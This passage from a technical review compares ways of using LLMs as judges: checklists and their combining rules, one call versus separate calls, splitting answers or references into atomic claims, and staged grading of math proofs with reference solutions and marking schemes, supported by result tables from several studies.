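With 10 checks and $q = 0.03$, the judge rejects a good answer with probability $1 - 0.97^{10} = 0.26$, even though it is right 97% of the time on each check. With 25 checks, it would reject 53% of good answers. To reject only 5% with 10 checks, the judge could wrongly fail a good answer on each check only about 0.5% of the time.

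A more forgiving rule has the opposite problem, because it can pass an answer with a fatal fault. Suppose only one of the 10 checks covers that fault, and it misses the fault 20% of the time. Each of the other nine checks still wrongly fails an answer 3% of the time. The table compares four rules under these invented rates.

| Rule | Good answers rejected | Faulty answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
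| All 10 checks must pass | 26% | 15% |
| At least 9 must pass | 3% | 80% |
| At least 8 must pass | 0.3% | 98% |
| Only 2 essential checks must pass, one of which covers the fault | 6% | 19% |

Scoring an answer by its share of yes replies is therefore a poor way to catch a single fatal fault, since the answer can make up for it on other checks. The last rule is a good compromise when the developer knows in advance which faults are fatal. The other eight checks can still contribute to a quality score, but they can't reject the answer.

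Real errors are probably not independent, because an oddly worded but correct answer may fail several checks. If all the mistakes fell on the same answers, the all-must-pass rule would reject only 3% of good ones. The rate for a given judge most likely lies between 3% and 26%, and the developer can measure it by running the checklist on answers known to be good. Neither CheckEval nor RocketEval tests an all-must-pass rule. The closest evidence is the rise in false rejections under Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt, which fails a response for one critical error.

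A developer can also have the judge answer the questions and then decide the final verdict itself. This lets the judge disregard a trivial no and reject an answer for a serious one, without anyone setting weights. However, the verdict doesn't have to follow from the replies. A judge could answer no to the third question about the $80 answer and still call the answer correct.

### Do checklists beat free-form judgement?

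Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval using 12 judges, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4 Turbo. With CheckEval, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.48 to 0.55 for dialogue. Judges that did badly with G-Eval gained the most. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.24 to 0.41 and GPT-4o from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo only from 0.51 to 0.52.

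The larger claim for CheckEval is that judges using it agree with one another more often. The table shows agreement on the summaries, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. For the middle column, Lee and colleagues reduced G-Eval's five-point scores to two categories, counting 4 and 5 as good.

| Judges | G-Eval | G-Eval in two categories | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
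| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Three large open models | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Three small open models | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

For the large models, more than half of the improvement came just from having two categories instead of five. Even with the checklist, the small models agreed poorly, so simple questions did not make them interchangeable.

G-Eval is also a fairly weak baseline, because its judges wrote only a score, and Chiang and Lee had already shown that a written analysis helps. Lee and colleagues did include SEEval, in which the judge writes a short justification first, but it averaged only 0.41 for summaries and 0.48 for dialogue. Chiang and Lee's method of analysing before rating reached 0.53 and 0.64 with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. CheckEval's best judge reached 0.55 and 0.65, so the two methods may perform almost equally well with a good judge.

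Lee and colleagues also asked three people to fill in the checklist for 20 summaries. Their checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings. Some of the gap is ordinary disagreement between raters, but some of it probably reflects things the original raters cared about that the checklist left out, which a judge would miss even if it answered every question correctly.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, gave free-form judgement a better chance. Without a checklist, their judges explained their reasons before the verdict. With one, they marked each question yes, no or not applicable, and then gave a free final verdict. GPT-4o wrote a list for each item in six different ways:

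- with a basic prompt
- with an added instruction to consider what a correct answer might be
- with half as many questions
- with one and a half times as many
- with a round of self-criticism and revision
- with a prompt from earlier work

The added instruction made the questions more specific. For the derivative of $2x^2 + 5x$, the basic list had a question about whether the response applied the right rule to $2x^2$, while the more specific list had one about whether it arrived at $4x + 5$.

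Eight judges, GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, used the checklists on two tasks. In the pairwise task, they chose which response better followed an instruction. Having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges, though checklists helped the small models only slightly. In the scoring task, the judges rated 250 responses from 1 to 5. Having no checklist was neither the best nor the worst option for any judge, so a badly chosen checklist could be worse than none. No single way of writing the checklists was best in every case.

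Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using the checklist only for difficult items. Each judge first gave ten verdicts without a checklist, and received one only if those verdicts disagreed by more than a set amount. Across the 48 combinations of eight judges and six kinds of checklist, selective use helped significantly in 20 on the pairwise task and in none on the scoring task.

The 20 successes came from four judges. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B improved with all six kinds of list, Qwen2.5 7B with five and Qwen2.5 32B with three. The other four judges did not improve significantly with any. Whether a checklist helps therefore seems to depend more on the judge than on how the list was written, so a developer has to test it on the judge they plan to use. The null result for scoring is weaker evidence. There were only 250 responses, and the human raters agreed only moderately with one another (correlations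 of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones), so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed.

Poor questions don't seem to explain the failures. Furuhashi and colleagues removed one question at a time from the checklists that had made Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts worse. In the pairwise task, 42% of the removals brought the verdicts closer to the human labels, but most of the changes were tiny, and random variation between runs could produce a similar figure even if the questions had no effect. They judged more than 85% of the questions whose removal helped most to be reasonable, and 77% of those reasonable questions matched criteria that people had written. The human raters may not have applied such criteria consistently.

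*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with longer instructions instead of checklists. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers to questions about images, after writing its own judging criteria and steps for each pair. The table shows how often it picked the better answer in both orders of presentation.

| Method | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
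|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 52.9% | 74.7% |
| New instructions for every pair | 52.9% | 74.2% |
| New instructions only where the two orders gave different verdicts, improved along the way | 64.8% | 80.8% |

On VL-RewardBench, the new instructions raised accuracy in a single order from 62.9% to 66.1%, but the judge's verdict also changed more often when the answers swapped places, which cancelled out the gain. In the selective method, GPT-4.1 also revised its approach after every four difficult pairs, using its own feedback, so the improvement isn't due to selection alone. When it revised its approach on every pair instead, it reached 64.6% on the first benchmark but only 72.7% on the second. Leaving the easy cases alone seems a sensible default, and swapping the answer order takes much less compute to find the hard ones than repeating the verdict ten times.

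### One question per call or the whole list at once

The judge can answer all the questions in one call or each question in a separate call. Separate calls prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones and may reduce the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects every answer.

When small, older models answered several checklist questions in one call, their earlier answers could influence later ones. Wei and colleagues set all the earlier answers in a list to yes, then to no, and checked whether the judge's next answer changed. It changed more often for questions further down the list, and smaller models were affected more. RocketEval therefore asks each question in a separate call. Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference between separate and combined calls in a pilot test, and put several questions in each call to save money.

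In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026), Rao and Callison-Burch tested both modes with three recent low-cost judges on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, from nine datasets with human labels. RiceChem (chemistry answers) and HealthBench (chatbot replies about health) have yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly have graded levels. The first four rows show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the judge read all the criteria for an answer at once instead of one per call.

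| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| All nine datasets | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| All except ELLIPSE | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Cost of separate calls, relative to one call | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |

On the yes-or-no criteria, the two modes were about equally accurate for every judge. After correction for the 27 comparisons, the only significant differences were on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by language learners graded on five levels. Reading the whole list raised Luna's accuracy on ELLIPSE by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Both judges had been grading the essays too harshly, and Luna's average error fell from 1.28 levels to 1.05.

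The two modes are similarly accurate but don't always give the same verdicts. Switching modes changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. Much of this is ordinary instability, since sending the same whole-list request twice changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts, respectively. A developer who switches modes partway through a project should therefore rejudge the earlier answers. For a new project with a recent judge, one call for the whole list is the better starting point, because it costs less and shows little sign of being less accurate.

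More reasoning did not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the separate calls at high reasoning effort, and each judge's overall accuracy across the nine datasets changed by at most 0.5 points. The only change on a single dataset that stayed significant after correction was Gemini's gain of 2.5 points on ELLIPSE. High effort cost 25% more than medium effort for Luna, 33% more for DeepSeek and 108% more for Gemini. Rao and Callison-Burch did not try high effort with the whole list in one call, where it might help more because the judge has more to keep track of.

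The same experiment tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which read the criteria and return a probability for each permitted reply without writing any text. On RiceChem, Jev was right 81.0% of the time and Decider 80.3%, compared with 76.1% to 79.2% for the three LLM judges using separate calls. On HealthBench, the decision models scored 77.1% and 75.4%, within the LLM judges' range of 70.4% to 79.6%. Running all nine datasets cost about $0.06 with Jev and between $1.84 and $20.59 with the LLM judges. A decision model is worth testing for a checklist if nobody will read the judge's explanations.

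Jev is less useful as a second opinion because LLM judges often share its most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the LLM judges' answers on Jev's 84 most confident errors in the graded datasets. The judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, the LLM judges repeated 32 of 36 verdicts on Jev's most confident errors, but fewer than half of those on the Decider's.

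Because the judges' errors are so similar, having a second judge recheck every no on an all-must-pass checklist would prevent far fewer false rejections than if the errors were independent. With independent errors and a 3% chance that each judge wrongly fails a good answer on any given check, the second judge would cut the share of good answers rejected over ten checks from 26% to 0.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect, in what they call an exploratory explanation, that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If they are right, rewriting a question that several judges get wrong would help more than adding another judge.

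## Checking an answer claim by claim against a reference

A judge that has a reference answer can take its checks from the answer and the reference instead of relying on someone to write a checklist. It splits one of the two texts into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each claim against the other text. Which text the judge splits can matter more than whether it splits one at all.

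### From FActScore to a single call

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied the method to chatbots' biographies of real people. One verdict per sentence was too crude for these texts, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{facts in the answer that the source supports}}{\text{all facts in the answer}}$$

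ChatGPT scored 58.3%. The human work cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated both steps. The automated scores came within 2% of the human ones.

Splitting claims into atomic facts produces a finer score, but it doesn't necessarily make a strong judge more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when it checked two to four atomic facts instead of each whole claim, which cost two to four times as much.

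*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in newer models when it tested whether judges could spot factual errors in reviewers' comments on scientific papers. Scores give the chance that a judge rates a wrong comment as less credible than a correct one, so guessing scores 50%. On reviews of language-processing papers, GPT-5.5 scored 63.2% when it judged whole comments, and the cheap decision model Jev scored 49.9%. After GPT-5.5 had rewritten each comment as explicit premises, Jev scored 63.0%, and GPT-5.5 was no more accurate than Jev at checking the same premises. Splitting the comments therefore raised Jev to about the accuracy of GPT-5.5 but did not improve GPT-5.5's own accuracy.

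Splitting also introduces errors. In a sample of correct comments from those reviews that the system had wrongly flagged, 58% of the failures came from premises that changed what the reviewer had said. Checking can go wrong too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested VeriScore, a later relative of FActScore that checks claims against web search results. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so an all-must-pass rule is risky here too.

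These systems originally used many separate calls. *VeriFastScore* (2025) merged claim extraction and checking, and ran 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. A general-purpose judge can also list the claims, check them and give its verdict in one reply.

### Which text to split

Suppose the question is which moons of Jupiter Galileo discovered, and the reference answer is Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto. One candidate answers "Io and Europa". Another names all four and adds Titan, which orbits Saturn.

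| | "Io and Europa" | All four, plus Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer that the reference supports | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Claims in the reference that the answer covers | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A judge that splits the first answer into claims gets a list of two, both true. It can check both correctly and still miss the omission of Ganymede and Callisto, because neither is on its list. To notice the omission, it has to go back to the reference and look for moons that aren't on the list. If it splits the reference instead, the list includes the two missing moons but not Titan, so the judge doesn't check Titan.

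Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call the share in the first row factual precision and the share in the second row factual recall. FActScore measures only precision, as Min and colleagues acknowledged, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Splitting the reference predates LLM judges. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) automates a decades-old method in which human assessors list the "nuggets" that a good answer should contain and mark each as vital or good to have.

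### Four ways to judge the same answers

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared these choices directly. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returned "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". Each design used a single call, with the same inputs and a comparable amount of instruction:

- Split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference.
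- Split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each.
- Split both texts and check in both directions.
- Use a holistic rubric covering correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, with an instruction not to split the answer into claims.

The holistic design also gives the judge criteria, since it states what to consider. The experiment therefore tests the effect of splitting and can't show whether criteria work better than simply asking for a verdict.

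Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and made two candidate answers per question, giving 400 rows per dataset. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose references cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with lists of answers. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference, labelled "supported". On TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, labelled "unsupported". On ASQA and QAMPARI, it contained the first half of the dataset's short answers and was labelled "partially supported".

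The table shows accuracy on ASQA. The numbers in brackets are the share of half answers that the judge correctly called partial. Zhang ran Sonnet 4.6 on only two of the designs.

| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 77.75% (55.5%) | 56.5% (16%) | 55% (12.5%) | 71.5% (43%) |
| Holistic rubric | 85% (70%) | 72% (46.5%) | 69.75% (45.5%) | 81% (62%) |
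| Split the reference | 97.5% (95%) | 93.25% (87%) | 86.75% (74.5%) | – |
| Split both | 90% (80%) | 80.25% (61%) | 75.5% (52%) | – |

Splitting the candidate into claims was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than using the rubric. With that method, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite scored little better than the 50% a judge would get by calling every answer "supported". Splitting the reference instead was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the rubric and used 28–29% more tokens.

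Splitting both the answer and the reference into claims was 7.5 to 13 points less accurate than splitting only the reference, even though the judge had to list the missing claims in both cases. Perhaps a second list, full of supported claims, makes the judge more likely to accept the answer. A developer who needs both checks could try running them in separate calls and combining the results with a fixed rule, though Zhang didn't test this.

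On QAMPARI, splitting the candidate was again the least accurate design, scoring 1.75 to 7 points below the rubric, but it still caught at least 86.5% of the half answers. The references are plain lists, so a judge can easily see when an answer gives only two of five names, whatever the prompt tells it to write down. The rubric was already right more than 99% of the time, so splitting the reference gained almost nothing, and it used 63–69% more tokens.

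On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate answer into claims did slightly better than the rubric with all four judges, by 0.5 to 3.25 points. The difference was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. One question was which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer was the right-hand side. With the rubric, Opus 4.6 called the candidate answer "partially supported". When it split the answer into claims, there was only one, which the reference didn't support, and it correctly returned "unsupported".

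Chen and colleagues cite Zhang's work as evidence that splitting can make omissions harder to detect. In the ASQA figures, splitting the candidate had this effect, but splitting the reference made them much easier to detect.

### Other differences between the prompts

Unlike the main candidate-splitting prompt, the rubric named completeness, and this difference alone could explain the gap. Zhang therefore tried a second candidate-splitting prompt that told the judge to focus on "factual accuracy and completeness". On 50 ASQA rows, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78%, while three versions of the rubric scored 88% to 94%. However, the steps in the new prompt still dealt only with the candidate's claims, so the judge had no step for checking completeness.

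None of the four main prompts defines "partially supported". For a judge that has just listed the candidate's claims, the natural meaning is that the reference supports only some of them. By that meaning, "Io and Europa" is fully supported, so some of the apparent errors may come from the missing definition, as with the under-specified answers in the trivia study.

The output fields the judge has to fill in also seem to matter. In another test on 50 ASQA rows, Zhang kept the rubric but replaced its output fields, including one for "unsupported or missing points", with the claim lists from the candidate-splitting prompt. Opus 4.6 got 44 rows right with the original rubric, 40 with the changed fields and 39 when it split the candidate. GPT-4.1 got 36, 31 and 29. Most of the drop appeared when only the fields changed. The counts are small, but a field for missing items is easy to add to a prompt.

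All of the prompts also asked for the verdict before the lists. A judge that follows this order without reasoning first decides before it writes down the claims. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much splitting the answer into claims can help. A developer who wants the checks to guide the verdict should ask for them first.

### Complete by whose standard?

Zhang's labels reward strict coverage of the reference, which is often more than the question requires. One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The candidate answer correctly gives 28 July 1923, but it is labelled "partially supported" because the reference adds that work on the arch began in 1928. A QAMPARI question asks for "something" that the carmaker Saipa manufactured, and an answer with two of the reference's five models counts as incomplete. Opus 4.6 accepted both answers when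 it split the candidate into claims, but marked both as partial when it split the reference. Many people would accept both answers.

Zhang also labelled 60 rows by hand, judging whether each answer was factually correct. These labels differed from the constructed ones on nine rows, all of them ASQA half answers that Zhang considered fully supported. Those nine differences were enough to reverse the ranking of the designs.

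| Rows judged correctly, out of 60 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constructed labels* | | | |
| Split the candidate | 53 | 49 | 48 |
| Holistic rubric | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the reference | 59 | 56 | 55 |
| *Zhang's own labels* | | | |
| Split the candidate | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| Holistic rubric | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Split the reference | 50 | 51 | 52 |

Differences of one or two rows are too small to rank the candidate-splitting judge above the rubric in general. Zhang was also the only labeller and may have seen the judges' verdicts. But both halves of the table use the same judge outputs and differ only in how they define a right answer.

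Another limitation is that the exact copies make a complete answer easy to recognise. Real answers use different words and rarely include every detail of a reference. When Zhang had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 write 100 new answers to ASQA questions, the judges that split the reference called only 19% to 36% of the full answers supported. Some of those answers really were incomplete, so the true error rate is unknown. Still, developers who split a long reference can expect the judge to fail many ordinary answers.

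### Missing facts in longer documents

Omissions matter more when the text is a medical record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on notes summarising medical consultations, with the transcript as the reference. The researchers, who work at a company that evaluates AI outputs, removed one fact from some notes, added or altered one in others, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one.

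Eight judges that read the whole note at once scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% on omissions, where 50% is guessing. Asking about completeness mostly made them more likely to flag any note, including correct ones. One yes-or-no judge went from flagging 9.6% of the notes with an omission to 40.3%, and from 8.9% of the correct notes to 31.8%.

Fox and colleagues extracted the important facts from the transcript before the judge saw the note, then checked whether the note contained each one. This method scored 79.5% on omissions, compared with 63.4% for the best of the eight judges. It had the same weakness as Titan on added or altered content, where it scored only 66.1%, compared with 93.9%.

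The list itself accounted for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, giving a whole-note judge the list of facts raised its score on omissions from 57.0% to 63.4%, while requiring a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list gave 78.6%. As with a checklist, the rule for combining the verdicts also mattered. With about 38 facts per note, applying a threshold to the average verdict caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same rate of false alarms.

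A single call can also check an answer claim by claim. One prompt had the judge list the transcript's facts and then look for each in the note. At high reasoning effort, with a majority vote over three runs, the judge flagged 6.2% of the correct notes and only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, which was the best detection rate in the study at a tolerable level of false alarms.

### Matching the checks to the label

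Before choosing what to split, a developer should decide what would make an answer wrong.

| What the verdict should mean | What the judge should list |
|---|---|
| Everything in the answer is true | The claims in the answer |
| The answer contains all the required content | The required items in the reference |
| Both | The required items, with a separate check for false claims |

"Required" in the table means that the list includes only facts essential to answering the question. For the bridge question, that includes the start date but not the date of the arch. A person can mark the essential items once for each reference, or a model can rate them. Jafari and colleagues had a model score each reference fact for relevance and importance, then weighted recall by those scores.

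Without an agreed list, a judge applies its own standard of completeness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on answers to patients' questions. Even when both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. When a judge wrongly called an answer incomplete, it was usually because the answer lacked something non-essential.

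*IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) includes a good example of a prompt that states its standard. The judge first identifies the key points of the reference. It accepts an answer only if the answer covers every key point and contains no error that contradicts the reference, and it ignores harmless additions. Under this prompt, "Io and Europa" clearly fails. The verdict on Titan is less clear, because Titan contradicts the reference only if the judge treats the four moons as the complete list. A developer whose references are complete lists should say so in the prompt.

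The reference may also have gaps, and asking a model to review it is a weak safeguard. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Qwen2.5 72B reviewed answer keys with planted errors. It caught 86% of the wrong items the researchers had added but identified only 37.5% of the correct items they had removed. Newer models may do better, but it is probably safer to have another person or model write a second reference from the source material without seeing the first, and then compare the two.

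## Judging mathematical solutions and proofs in stages

Checking claims one by one isn't enough for a proof, because every claim can be true while the argument is still invalid. Each step also has to follow from the earlier ones. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 24 for every odd number $n$, and a candidate answers:

1. $n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$.
2. Both $n-1$ and $n+1$ are even, so the product is divisible by 4.
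3. One of any three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3, and the product is even, so it is divisible by 6.
4. The product is divisible by 4 and by 6, so it is divisible by 24.

All four statements about the product are true, but the last one doesn't follow, since 12 is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24. A correct proof would add that one of two consecutive even numbers is always divisible by 4, so the product is divisible by 8 as well as by 3.

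Researchers have tried several ways of getting a judge to notice such a step.

| Procedure | What the judge does with this proof |
|---|---|
| Whole-solution check | Reads all four steps and decides whether the proof is correct |
| Error types | Looks for named faults, such as guessing or circular reasoning |
| Step-by-step check | Asks of each step whether it follows from the earlier ones |
| Comparison with a reference | Looks for the divisibility by 8 that the reference solution proves |
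| Rewriting first | Restates step 4 as "a number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24" and checks that claim alone |

### Naming the errors and checking each step

Models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions that the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 204 competition problems. On the 146 problems with a final answer, the models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those had sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had sound reasoning. Most of the flaws were logical fallacies or guesses, such as generalising from a few examples.

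Guo and colleagues then built ParaStepVerifier, which splits a solution into steps and has the judge check each one in a separate call. Each call includes the whole solution, but the judge checks only whether the current step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The prompt also lists types of error to look for. ParaStepVerifier rejects the solution if any step fails.

They tested the two ingredients separately, measuring success by the F1 score for finding flawed solutions. If the judge rejects $R$ flawed solutions, accepts $A$ flawed ones and rejects $S$ sound ones, then

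$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{2R + A + S}$$

| Judge | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution, error types listed | Step by step, error types listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9% | 57.6% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| o1-mini | 60.8% | 68.6% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

On average, listing the error types added about 10 points and checking step by step added about 5. The list is also much cheaper because it only lengthens the prompt. The full method cost about 2.6 times as much as the plain whole-solution check. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the separate calls added almost nothing once the prompt listed the error types. The list is therefore the better option for a developer to try first.

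Separate calls may help more on long solutions. With error types listed in both cases, step-by-step checking raised QwQ-32B's score from 72.2% to 84.9% on solutions with more than seven steps, and from 66.7% to 85.7% on those with more than nine. However, only about a quarter of the solutions had more than seven steps. The scores for the longest ones all equal simple fractions, such as 2/3 and 6/7, which suggests they come from a handful of solutions.

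The gains are hard to interpret because the plain whole-solution prompt asked for a verification "explaining how the proof correctly solves the problem", which encourages the judge to defend the proof. Some of the benefit of the error list may come from countering this bias.

The F1 score also favors strictness when most solutions are flawed. On the 146 problems with final answers, 88 solutions had flawed reasoning, so a judge that rejected everything would get an F1 of 75%. Most of the whole-solution judges scored lower, though the comparison is rough because the table also covers 58 proof problems. Without separate counts of false acceptances and false rejections, it's unclear how much better the judges became at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. This is a concern when every step must pass, because wrong rejections add up over many checks, as they do with a checklist.

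Gemini 2.5 Pro, a better model, scored 83.3% with the plain whole-solution prompt, almost exactly what Gemini 2.0 Flash scored with the full staged method. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost nearly ten times as much.

### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Olympiad graders give each solution a score from 0 to 7, so they must decide how much an incomplete proof is worth. The proof about $n^3 - n$ could deserve 6 points if the last step is a small slip, or 3 if the divisibility by 8 is the main difficulty. A marking scheme settles this by assigning points to each part of the argument.

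Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested how such a marking scheme affects a judge's scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro used reference solutions to write a scheme for each of 145 competition problems. One scheme, for a problem about polynomials, gave two points for a pigeonhole argument and capped the score at three if the proof stopped there. Five experts then used the schemes to score 435 model-written proofs, and were allowed to credit valid alternative approaches.

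The table shows how far each judge's scores were from the experts' on average, in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

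The marking scheme alone cut the error by 36% to 54%. DeepSeek-R1 with the marking scheme was more accurate than o3 with neither the scheme nor the reference solution. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3.

Without a reference or scheme, o3 over-scored weak proofs, those in the 0 to 2 range, by an average of 1.7 points. It under-scored good proofs, those in the 5 to 7 range, giving them 0.8 points less than the judge with both aids did. Ma and colleagues conclude that a judge without these aids has trouble telling how far a proof has progressed.

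Some of the improvement comes from the judge using the same scheme as the graders. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme, its scores agreed less with the experts', whether the scheme came from the same model and prompt as the original or from a different model. The judge still had the reference solution in both tests, so it had lost no mathematical information. The new schemes presumably divided the points differently. A developer should therefore give human graders and the judge the same scheme, and expect less agreement with graders who used another one or none.

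Ma and colleagues' best judge, ProofGrader, takes the median score from five runs of o3 with both aids. When they used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, human graders gave its picks an average of 4.14 points. Picks by an o3 judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, and the best possible picks would have averaged 4.62. Binary verdicts work poorly for this task because they can't rank two incomplete proofs.

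A reference solution seems to matter much less when the verdict is only correct or incorrect. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), judges marked 292 model-written proofs. GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time without a reference solution and 89.0% with one. o3's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.9%, and a model with 8 billion parameters gained the most, at 4.7 points. None of the changes was statistically significant. Two human graders agreed with each other 90.4% of the time, so the best judges had little room to improve.

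### From one call to five steps

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found a similar difference between how well a judge spotted complete proofs and how well it scored incomplete ones. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum reasoning budget. In the single-call version, it analysed the proof step by step, listed the errors and gave a score from 0 to 7.

The longer workflow starts from human solutions to the same problem. The judge groups them by approach and picks the group closest to the candidate proof. It then breaks the matching solution into its main ideas, divides the seven points among them, and grades the candidate. A three-step version keeps the matching solution but leaves out the analysis and the marking scheme.

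The table shows the average error in points on two sets of graded proofs. MathArena publishes model-written solutions to recent competitions, and the IMO Shortlist contains problems proposed for the olympiad.

| Workflow | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Three steps: matching reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Five steps: reference and marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
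| Five steps, more points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Five steps, points for each milestone reached | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Five steps, combining the previous two schemes | 1.50 | 1.36 |

The single-call judge had larger errors on both sets than the 1.87 and 1.68 that would have resulted from giving every proof the average grade. It hardly ever gave a score below 3, even to proofs with no real progress. But it separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, so a developer who only needs to know whether a proof is complete may not need the longer workflow.

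On MathArena, the reference alone made little difference. Nearly all of the gain came with the marking scheme, which the judge wrote itself after reading a correct solution. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because averaging repeated runs of the single-call judge gave no consistent benefit. The grouping, the analysis and the marking scheme don't depend on the candidate solution, so a developer can save computation by preparing them once per problem and reusing them.

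One limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all 90 of the Shortlist proofs that it then judged. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, three of four models judged their own proofs less accurately than those of any other model. o3, for instance, correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 84.8% to 87.8% of those by the other three models.

### When extra stages don't help

RefGrader's extra stages gave the judge extra information. Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of stages alone, with the reference and marking scheme available throughout. In their two-stage version, the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its main errors, then used that list to score the proof. They also compared a flexible instruction, which let the judge credit alternative approaches, with a strict one that penalised any departure from the scheme.

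Each cell shows the average error, followed by the average amount by which the judge over-scored (+) or under-scored (−).

| Judge | One stage, flexible | One stage, strict | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 1.07 (−0.10) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 1.25 (+0.32) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.23 (+0.32) | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 (+0.73) | – | 1.30 (+0.53) |

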